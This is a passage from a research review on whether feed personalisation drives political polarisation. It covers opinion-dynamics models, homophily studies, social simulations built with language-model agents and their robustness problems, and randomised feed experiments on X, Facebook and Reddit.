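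This is the most direct test so far of what a measured influence rule implies for personalisation, but the result depends on the starting opinions. The simulated population began evenly spread across the scale, where only 4% of random pairs are more than 0.8 apart, so repulsion was too rare to matter. In a population already split into two equal camps at 0.05 and 0.95, half of all random meetings would pair people far enough apart to repel each other. Removing personalisation might then keep the camps apart. According to the paper, people with strong opinions also post more than others, whereas all the simulated agents were equally likely to speak.

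The result also depends on which study is used. With the second study's estimates, 0.18 for α and 0.36 for β, repulsion would start when two people's opinions differ by about half the scale, so it could affect many more meetings. Those estimates are too uncertain to support the opposite conclusion, since the posts may have had no effect at all. But they show how little can be learned from the data about the distance at which repulsion starts, and that distance largely determines whether a more open feed helps or harms.

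### Fitting the spread of opinion on a whole platform

Researchers who can't observe individuals' opinions changing can still compare a model's final opinions with those on a platform. *The drivers of online polarization* (Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi, 2022) uses data on discussions of vaccines on Facebook, abortion on Twitter, and politics and news on Reddit and Gab. For each platform, it plots users' opinions against the average opinion of the people they interacted with. Two camps that talk mainly among themselves appear as separate clusters on the plot.

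The model has 5,000 users who move towards the average opinion of the friends they can see. Three settings control the feed. The first sets how wide a window of opinions a user sees. The second shifts this window towards the nearer extreme, and the third strengthens ties to friends inside the window and weakens ties to those outside it. Without a shift, a user at 0.7 whose window extends 0.2 in each direction sees opinions from 0.5 to 0.9. A shift of 0.1 changes this range to 0.6 to 1, so moving towards the average of visible friends can be enough to make the user more extreme.

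Valensise and colleagues ran 900 combinations of settings, including different starting opinions. They scored each with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They did the same for two rival models. Baumann and colleagues' model combines a preference for similar contacts with a reinforcement rule like Franco and Couto's. In the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, users may shift their opinions towards or away from posts and cut ties with the people who posted them.

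No model fitted every platform well. Baumann and colleagues' model, for example, could not reproduce the extreme division over vaccines on Facebook. In all three models, many different settings fitted almost equally well, so the researchers examined the best-fitting 5% instead of only the best one.

The researchers interpret the Facebook results as a sign of substantial algorithmic filtering and the Reddit and Gab results as a sign of mild filtering, but the evidence for this is thin. The best settings for Facebook included a fairly wide window, which hides less, so the division presumably came from the shift towards extremes and the strengthening of ties. On Reddit and Gab, the fit depended mostly on the starting opinions, which the researchers had also chosen to match the data. The platforms also differed in topic, and a debate about vaccines may divide people more than general news does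 under any algorithm.

A more basic problem is that no fit to final opinions could show whether the window comes from the platform or from users. Valensise and colleagues assume that the algorithm hides distant opinions, but as with bounded confidence, the arithmetic is the same if users see those opinions and ignore them.

### How similar are the people users engage with?

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) measured contacts without modelling how opinions change. They studied two years of replies in a Reddit politics forum, Twitter replies about Covid-19, and Twitter follower networks on six contentious subjects, including abortion and gun control. They estimated opinions from the sentiment of users' posts or from the links they shared.

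Researchers calculated the gap between the lowest and highest opinions among the people each user replied to or followed. They then rewired the network at random, keeping each user's number of contacts, and repeated the calculation. The real gaps were narrower than the random ones in all three data sets. In a stricter test that preserved the width of the gaps, about 56% to 60% of Reddit users were closer in opinion to their most distant contact than chance would predict, compared with a benchmark of 50%. In the follower networks, the figure was generally above 70%.

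Luan and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the strength of the tie, since following someone is a more lasting choice than replying once. But the follower networks also covered more divisive subjects, on which most users were already in one of two camps. Comparing the same users' follows and replies on the same subject would separate the two explanations. Replies are also ambiguous, because many are arguments.

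Many users had contacts whose opinions ranged further from their own on one side than on the other. On Reddit and in the Covid-19 data, users at the extremes engaged more with people closer to the local mainstream than with people more extreme than themselves. Much of this pattern also appeared in the randomised networks, because there are more people in the mainstream to engage with. Most of the simulations described so far use the same limit on both sides of a user's opinion, which seems too simple for such users.

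The results support models in which contact is concentrated among users with similar opinions, but don't show why. Users may prefer like-minded people, the algorithm may suggest them, or both. The results also don't show that contact makes users more alike. According to Luan and colleagues, an earlier attempt to fit bounded confidence to opinion changes in the Reddit data found only limited support for it.

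### Telling selection from influence

None of the studies of live platforms can separate selection from influence, because they observe only the combined result. For example, a hypothetical researcher might know how often a friend's post changes a user's opinion but not whether the user saw the post.

| Friend's opinion | Observed changes per post | Filtering: posts seen | Filtering: changes per post seen | Closed minds: posts seen | Closed minds: changes per post seen |
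|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Moderately distant | 5% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Very distant | 1% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1% |

Both explanations fit the observed column exactly, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them. But if the platform stopped filtering, very distant friends would change users' opinions ten times as often under the first explanation and no more often under the second.

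Friends can also be alike without having influenced each other, since they may have become friends because they agreed or may have reacted to the same events. Kozitsin found that VKontakte users were more likely to become extreme if their friends held extreme views on either side. Extreme friends who agreed with them might have reinforced their opinions, and those who disagreed might have driven them further away. But Kozitsin also showed that the results on opinion change can be explained without users moving towards or away from their friends' opinions in response to them.

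To estimate the selection rule, researchers need the platform's record of all the posts it could have shown each user and which ones it did show. They could then compare the shares of close and distant opinions in the feed with the shares among all the available posts. Records of when users follow and unfollow people would help separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own.

The before-and-after comparison described earlier could reveal the influence rule, as long as researchers measure opinions separately from the accounts people follow, for instance by survey. If the platform randomly withholds a post from some users who would otherwise have seen it, the difference between the groups can't come from prior agreement or from the news. Keijzer and co-authors randomised the posts in their first study, but every group in that study read posts.

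Such a test would need many participants. The strongest pull in the first study was about 4% of the scale, while individual answers varied by about 22% around the model's predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a pull of that size at a single distance, researchers would need roughly 400 people who saw a post and 400 who didn't. If an ordinary post in a feed had half that effect, they would need four times as many people.

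## Simulations with language-model users

Most of the influence rules so far have been formulas or tables of probabilities, which treat two posts with the same opinion alike, even if one is friendly and the other is rude. Some researchers now replace the rule with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They give it a description of a user and a post, and it generates what the user does or thinks next.

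The wording of a post can affect how far simulated users change their opinions. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026), simulated users who opposed remote work read a post in favour of it. Their opinions moved towards the post by an average of 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, but by only 0.06 when the post included a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed.

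### One round on a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 simulated users. Each has a persona, a written description based on answers to the American National Election Studies survey. It covers traits such as age, income, religion, party and hobbies. One round works like this:

1. The program picks a user at random.
2. It fills the user's timeline with ten posts. Five come from accounts the user follows. **The ranking algorithm chooses the other five** from accounts the user doesn't follow, favouring posts with many reposts.
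3. The language model reads the persona and the timeline, and chooses whether the user reposts something or writes a post about a news headline.
4. If the user reposts, the model also reads the author's profile and follower count, and decides whether the user follows the author.

The algorithm controls only half of each timeline, and the language model makes all the users' choices.

Simulations differ in how much the agents remember. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), the text given to the model (the prompt) includes up to five earlier rounds. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' study, agents remember only their current opinion.

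### Do echo chambers need a recommendation algorithm?

Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed whom, rather than changes in opinion. They used the E–I index, which is the number of ties between parties minus the number within parties, divided by the total. After 10,000 steps, the index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines. The most popular 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than others.

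They then tested six remedies.

| Change to the platform | Main results |
|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers newest first | Attention much more equal, parties just as separate, strong partisans' advantage larger |
| Show fewer highly reposted posts | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Ties across parties up from 8% to 13%, partisans' advantage smaller, attention slightly less equal |
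| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, little effect on the network's structure |
| Hide user profiles | Little effect |

The chronological feed cut the most popular user's followers from 203 to 56, because reposts no longer gave a post extra exposure. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more once popular posts lost this advantage.

They conclude that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform doesn't quite show this, because it already recommended popular posts from strangers. The chronological version is a better test, and the parties were just as separate there. In this simulation, echo chambers come from the language model's choices about whom to repost and follow, and they form even without popularity ranking or an algorithm that favours like-minded users.

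Those choices depend heavily on how researchers write the personas. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, kept the platform the same and removed partisan statements from the personas in three stages: first the lists of people and groups the user loves or hates, then the user's party, and finally the user's vote in 2020. The agents still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of issues they considered important.

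With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. Removing the lists made no difference, but removing the party as well produced the largest increase in cross-party ties. With all three gone, their share approached the 21.5% that an earlier study found among American state legislators on Twitter. The pattern was the same with a chronological feed and with one that boosted opponents' posts. Removing partisan statements only from the profiles that other users see had little effect.

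This considerably weakens the 2025 result. Some separation is realistic, since a network with 21.5% of its ties across parties has an E–I index of −0.57. But the near-total separation came largely from a few sentences in the personas. Those sentences may also explain why most remedies did so little, because a feed can hardly connect agents whose instructions make them avoid each other. A fairer test would repeat all six remedies with less partisan personas.

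Michailidis and colleagues found that removing the lists of loves and hates from the personas brought the agents' feelings about the parties into line with the survey, but left their follows unrealistic. Removing everything made the follows more realistic but the feelings too mild. The researchers don't claim to have found the right persona. Their comparison networks consisted of politicians and people who follow politicians, so they provide little evidence about ordinary users.

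### Recommended links and recommended posts

In an October 2026 study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, agents' opinions can change. In the main experiment, each of 100 agents has about five contacts and holds one of eleven opinions on remote work, scored from −1 to 1. At each step one agent writes a post and its contacts read it. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then generates each reader's new opinion from the post, the reader's current opinion and stubbornness, and whether the reader knows the author.

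The researchers compared two ways of recommending. One adds 200 links before the simulation starts, and the other shows each post to four additional users. With either method, a post has about nine readers on average instead of five. In each case, the algorithm favours either users who share many contacts or users who are close to each other in both the network and their opinions.

The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1. After 200 steps, it averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. All four increases were statistically significant over ten runs. But agents also read more posts when they had recommendations, so the researchers made a second comparison, stopping each simulation with recommendations once its agents had read as many posts as the agents without them.

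| Recommendation | Polarisation after the same number of readings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Links, by shared contacts | 0.68 |
| Links, by network and opinion | 0.69 |
| Posts, by shared contacts | 0.68 |
| Posts, by network and opinion | 0.72 |

The remaining increases of 0.04 to 0.08 are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15. Larger numbers of recommendations sometimes led to lower final polarisation than moderate numbers, possibly because they brought in more people who disagreed.

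None of the algorithms recommended users purely at random, so the study shows the effect of adding recommendations, not of personalising them. A case study in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), designed to reproduce an earlier echo-chamber simulation, comes closer to testing personalisation. Agents who saw opposing views ended up much less polarised than agents who saw views similar to their own.

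The prompt in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' study also makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers tell the language model that an agreeing post can make a user more extreme, a convincing one can win the user over, and a strongly opposing one can push the user away. They add that one post usually changes little and that none of these reactions is automatic. But because the instructions already describe reinforcement and repulsion, the agents' behaviour is poor evidence that people react this way.

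The agents often showed repulsion, moving further towards their own side after a post from the other side. This happened in 31% of cases with GPT-4.1-mini and in 40% with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Keijzer and co-authors found only weak signs of repulsion in people. Rerunning the simulation without the three suggested reactions would show how much of the polarisation comes from the prompt.

### Real people among simulated users

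*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) measured opinion change in people rather than simulating it. Each of 122 participants spent ten minutes on a platform with 30 simulated users discussing universal basic income. The simulated users were either moderate or polarised, and 30%, 50% or 70% of the posts in the feed were in favour of basic income.

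Neither the tone of the debate nor the mix of posts had a significant effect on participants' opinions. The largest average change was 0.41 points against basic income on a five-point scale, among people who saw a polarised debate with mostly opposing posts. In the other five groups, the average change was 0.1 points or less. With about 40 people per mix, the study was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.3 points or more, or 7% of the scale. The strongest pull in Keijzer and co-authors' first study was about 4%, so this study could easily have missed an effect of realistic size.

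The mix of posts did affect behaviour. Participants liked, shared, followed or commented about nine times on average when most posts opposed basic income, compared with about five times when the feed was balanced. When the debate was polarised, participants found it more emotional and wrote fewer comments (0.28 per person, compared with 0.77 when it was not).

This design depends less on whether agents think like people, because the language model only had to write believable posts. Donkers and Ziegler defend their method on the same grounds, though one participant complained that all the messages seemed AI-generated and very similar. The simulated users also wrote nothing new during the ten minutes, so nobody got a reply, and the experiment can't show what happens when users and their feeds keep influencing each other.

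### Do the agents change their minds as people do?

Researchers have rarely checked this directly. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares its agents' opinions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model and finds sharper shifts where that model predicts gradual ones. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to how real people behave.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in Britain give their opinions on three topics before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated every participant, using the same comments and a persona based on that person's answers.

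When the models received participants' real starting opinions, five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction. Their predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average on a five-point scale. Simulated opinions changed more often than participants' opinions did, but usually by less, and the models generally produced too few extreme opinions. The models' rankings of how convincing comments were had almost no relation to participants' rankings. A simulation with this weakness would be unreliable for choosing which posts a feed should promote to change minds.

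All six models failed to predict the final opinions when they had to guess the starting ones from age, education, personality and similar traits. This is a serious problem for long simulations, because each round starts from opinions the model generated in the previous one, so errors build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". It could affect Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulation from the beginning, because the starting opinions there come from a formula.

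Pohl and colleagues' agents were too neutral, whereas Michailidis and colleagues' agents with full personas were too partisan. Researchers therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that simulated users are always more polarised than real ones, or always less.

Li and colleagues instead checked the effect of a change to the feed. They simulated 13,835 users with GPT-4o-mini and added news posts to each user's 40-post feed. When they added two posts, the share of likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news rose by 1.33 percentage points for each point that news gained as a share of the feed. When they added four, it rose by 1.11. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, the corresponding increase in news viewing was 1.36 points. The similarity is encouraging, but the simulation measured reactions to posts on one platform, while the field experiment measured videos watched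 on another.

Li and colleagues' results on ranking are harder to believe. Moving the two added posts from random positions to first and third place made the simulated users react to news about seven times as often. In the unchanged feeds, 70% of all reactions went to the first three posts. By comparison, D'Ignazi and colleagues' human participants were only about twice as likely to click on the first of ten articles as on the tenth. Li and colleagues warn that the model reads the whole feed at once, and that language models are known to treat text differently depending on its position in a long input. Their simulation may therefore exaggerate the effect of ranking.

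### Changing the model or the prompt

Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a Llama or DeepSeek model, and Michailidis and colleagues' results held across four models. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found higher polarisation with recommendations in most combinations of model and topic. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

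Agreement between models can also disappear after a trivial change in formatting. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. Rewriting the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. With DeepSeek-V3.2, changing the persona's format shifted cooperation by at most about one point.

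Ye and colleagues' echo-chamber simulation, which had 100 agents with fixed opinions, was less sensitive to changes in its setup. Doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%, while changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference. A small change in the starting network had a larger effect, raising the share from 46% to 54%. The researchers don't consider this sensitivity to the starting network a flaw, because real networks also differ, but it limits how widely a result applies.

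Some researchers object that every method is sensitive to such choices. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have standard checks for this, and that simulations with language models need their own. They would accept a lightly tested simulation as a source of ideas, but want much stronger checks before anyone uses one to recommend a policy.

### Could the model be repeating what it has read?

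The text used to train language models presumably includes many articles about echo chambers and hostility between Democrats and Republicans. In their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn that a simulated pattern may come from what the model learned from such text rather than from the agents' interactions. They also found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable, a test that a model would easily pass if it had learned the usual story about polarisation.

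Michailidis and colleagues' results fit this worry. Before the agents had interacted, every Democratic agent with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. The researchers also told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. This divided the network much less than politics did, perhaps because the model's training data contained far less about feuds over soccer. The difference could also be because the personas contained more statements about politics than about soccer.

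Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by inventing two parties and an issue that appear in no existing text, and giving them as much space in the personas as real politics gets. Li and colleagues suggest another test, which is to publish a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people, so that the model cannot have read the results.

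## Experiments that change what people see

In a randomised trial on a real platform, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare these users with others whose feeds stayed the same. The researchers therefore don't have to assume how people respond to posts.

The main difficulty in these experiments is controlling the feed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms routinely run large experiments but usually don't disclose them, and rarely let outside academics take part. Some researchers therefore ask users to install a browser extension that rearranges posts after the platform sends them and before the user sees them. Others pay people to switch to a setting the platform already offers.

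### Hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in Americans' X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of what participants saw before the extension changed their feeds.

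The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. Both had three days of normal feeds, then seven days of changed ones. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it took hostile posts that fitted the user's own politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the user's feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table gives the results from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

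| Experiment | Hostile posts seen, compared with control | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals nearly include zero, so either effect could be tiny. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is reassuring. Removing nine in ten hostile posts changed feelings about as much as adding a quarter more. This may be because the added posts all came from the user's own side, while the removed ones could come from either, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

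Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 4 points) while they were using X. These effects had gone by the final survey, the day after the trial, so it is unclear how long the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted. The sample excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

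The extension selected posts by their hostility, whereas most of the simulations select them by their author's opinion.

### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes like this work over a longer period. Its extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The study randomly assigned 9,386 American users to a control group or one of five rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

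| Ranking | Change to the feed | Reduction in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
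| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | 0.044 standard deviations |

Averaged over all five, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

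Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the rankings undid two and a half years of growth. The effect is smaller than that comparison suggests. The difference was 0.027 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen user with a changed feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen control user about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings did nothing.

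The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. The rankings had no detectable effect on empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, although the people who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing the rankings on every device might have a larger effect.

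The interventions reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Reducing hostility therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform, though participants reported slightly worse experiences. Most of that decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that users didn't follow.

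### Turning X's algorithm on and off

These extensions rearranged posts that a platform's own algorithm had already chosen. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithm itself in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X already let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a ranked feed that also included posts from strangers. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before the trial.

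| Feed before and during the trial | Prioritise Republican issues | Call investigations of Trump unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

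Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the policy and news questions. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the estimates imply a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations between the effect of turning the algorithm on and the reverse effect of turning it off, which is roughly three times the gap's standard error.

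Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative political activists. After the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence remains. In the models' terms, changing the feed ranking had also changed the network.

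The table leaves some doubt about this explanation. After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. Either the effect levels off within weeks or the two groups differed to begin with. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were older and more educated. Reweighting the sample for such traits didn't change the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a wish for control over one's feed.

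A filter bubble doesn't explain the shift well. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose from 32% to 33%. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, so it showed them more of the other side than their own choice of accounts did. The larger rise in conservative posts resembles the asymmetric version of Kozitsin's matrix F, in which one opinion gets through more often than the other.

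Estimates of how much people on X see from the other side depend heavily on what researchers count. *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a trial in which Americans read X through a phone app for 28 days around the 2024 election. Among Democrats whose feeds the researchers did not change, about 64% of the political content came from the other side, far above the 9.3% that Gauthier and colleagues found for Democrats in 2023. Part of the difference may be real, but Jaidka and colleagues could score only 17% of account appearances, mainly those of well-known political figures, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classified the text of every post.

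### The 2020 election studies

Academics and Meta jointly ran the largest trials, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They had expected this to reduce polarisation over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The chronological feed changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another trial, of about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that there was limited evidence that the changes in people's feeds had affected their political attitudes.

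If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the platform X, the chronological feed may have failed to change opinions because its users had already spent years with the algorithm and kept following the accounts they had found through it.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial that comes closest to testing the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis. For three months, Facebook moved down all content in users' feeds from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics. The final sample had 23,377 people.

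| Source of posts seen | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight main measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and opinions on issues. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. They calculated that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations on affective polarisation, smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues found later.

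One reason may be that the change involved little politics. The average user saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but political posts made up only about 7% of a typical Facebook user's feed. At that rate, three or four of the 51 would have been political. People also responded by liking and commenting on a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

Mäs and Flache's argument model would have predicted the same result. In their simulations, no population split into two lasting camps when at least 14% of meetings crossed the divide. In the trial, the share of posts from the other side, excluding neutral sources, rose from 28% to 44%. Both figures are above 14%, so the change should not affect whether a split occurs. The trial therefore can't rule out harm from much stronger separation. It does count against strong repulsion, because people who saw more from their opponents didn't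 become more hostile or more extreme.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the chronological-feed trial compared that feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day until the following March, a period that covers just over half of the trial.

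The dispute is mainly about the finding that the algorithmic feed had a 41% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the two teams' measures were comparable and the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's. Even if the changes had been in force throughout the trial, it would have been about 22% lower. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller than Guess and colleagues reported.

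The effect on the attitude results is harder to judge. A less restrained algorithm might have polarised its users more, leaving more room for the chronological feed to reduce polarisation. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have led to different results. But readers couldn't know that the system had changed partway through, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. The same problem could affect the trials on X, since a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers.

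### Choosing whom people meet

Other experiments change whose opinions people see and leave the rest of the feed unchanged. Christopher Bail and co-authors, in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative on policy questions. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

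This looks like repulsion, and it is the best-known evidence for Zuckerberg's warning about opposing articles. However, the messages came from prominent partisans, whom people may reject more readily than a friend or neighbour. By contrast, in a trial by Levy (2021), asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side reduced affective polarisation by about 1 degree, according to Stray and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Bail and co-authors measured policy opinions, while Levy's figure is for feelings about the parties.

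*Reducing opinion polarization* (Balietti et al., 2021) tested whether shared traits make an opponent more persuasive. The researchers matched people who shared non-political traits, and varied how many they shared and whether the two agreed on government redistribution of wealth. Each participant saw a profile listing what they had in common with their match, then read the match's short personal essay on redistribution. Opinions moved closer together, and people who felt close to their match were more likely to move towards the match's view.

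These results suggest that two football fans could discuss a tax without driving each other away. They don't establish that the shared traits were responsible, because the researchers could assign traits but not the feeling of closeness. A reader who already half agreed with an essay may have felt closer to its author for that reason. Learning that a match disagreed with them also made people feel much less close, so on a real platform they might unfollow that person before a second post could have any effect.

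### Disliking opponents and disagreeing with them

The trials on X show that dislike and disagreement can change separately. In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, opinions on policy and the news changed, but a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation did not (estimated change −0.004 standard deviations). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are too rigid to change quickly, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Piccardi and colleagues changed them in a week. The content of the posts seems to explain the difference better, because X's algorithm changed the political balance of the feed, while Piccardi and colleagues' extension changed how much hostility people saw.

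When Gauthier and colleagues write that the algorithm had no significant effect on polarisation, they mean affective polarisation. The shift to the right seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the two sides' opinions moved further apart, which is what polarisation means in most opinion models. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference between the groups.

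The reductions in affective polarisation on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are therefore only indirect evidence about the simulations, which predict opinions.

### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

All the platform trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people among millions. Politicians, news outlets and the participants' friends kept posting as before. The simulations, by contrast, predict what happens when a platform changes every feed and people then influence each other for a long time.

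A calculation with the Friedkin-Johnsen model shows how changing one user's feed can have a different effect from changing everyone's. Suppose two equal camps have fixed inner opinions of −1 and 1, and 20% of the posts in each feed come from the other camp. The platform raises this share to 30%, either for one user whose inner opinion is 1 or for everyone. The table gives the opinion that this user ends up expressing.

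| Influence of the feed | Before | Only this user's feed changes | Every feed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to that of the inner opinion | 0.714 | 0.643 | 0.625 |
| Four times that of the inner opinion | 0.385 | 0.323 | 0.294 |

When every feed changes, the user's own camp also becomes more moderate, and its posts pull the user further towards the middle. In the first case, a trial on single users would find an effect of 0.071, but the full effect is 0.089, a quarter larger. In the second case, the full effect is nearly 50% larger than such a trial would find.

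In other models, a trial could even mislead researchers about the direction of the effect. In Peralta and colleagues' copying model, if a trial hid a few people's friends who disagreed with them, those people would change their minds less often, and a researcher might conclude that filtering keeps people divided. But hiding opponents from everyone could let one opinion take over if the population had no separate communities.

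Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a platform adopts them for everyone. They cite research in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising content, which would improve other people's feeds too. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if hostile posts stopped spreading. Both effects are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. D'Ignazi and colleagues included part of this feedback by letting participants' clicks change the ranking that later participants saw, though the supply of articles stayed fixed.

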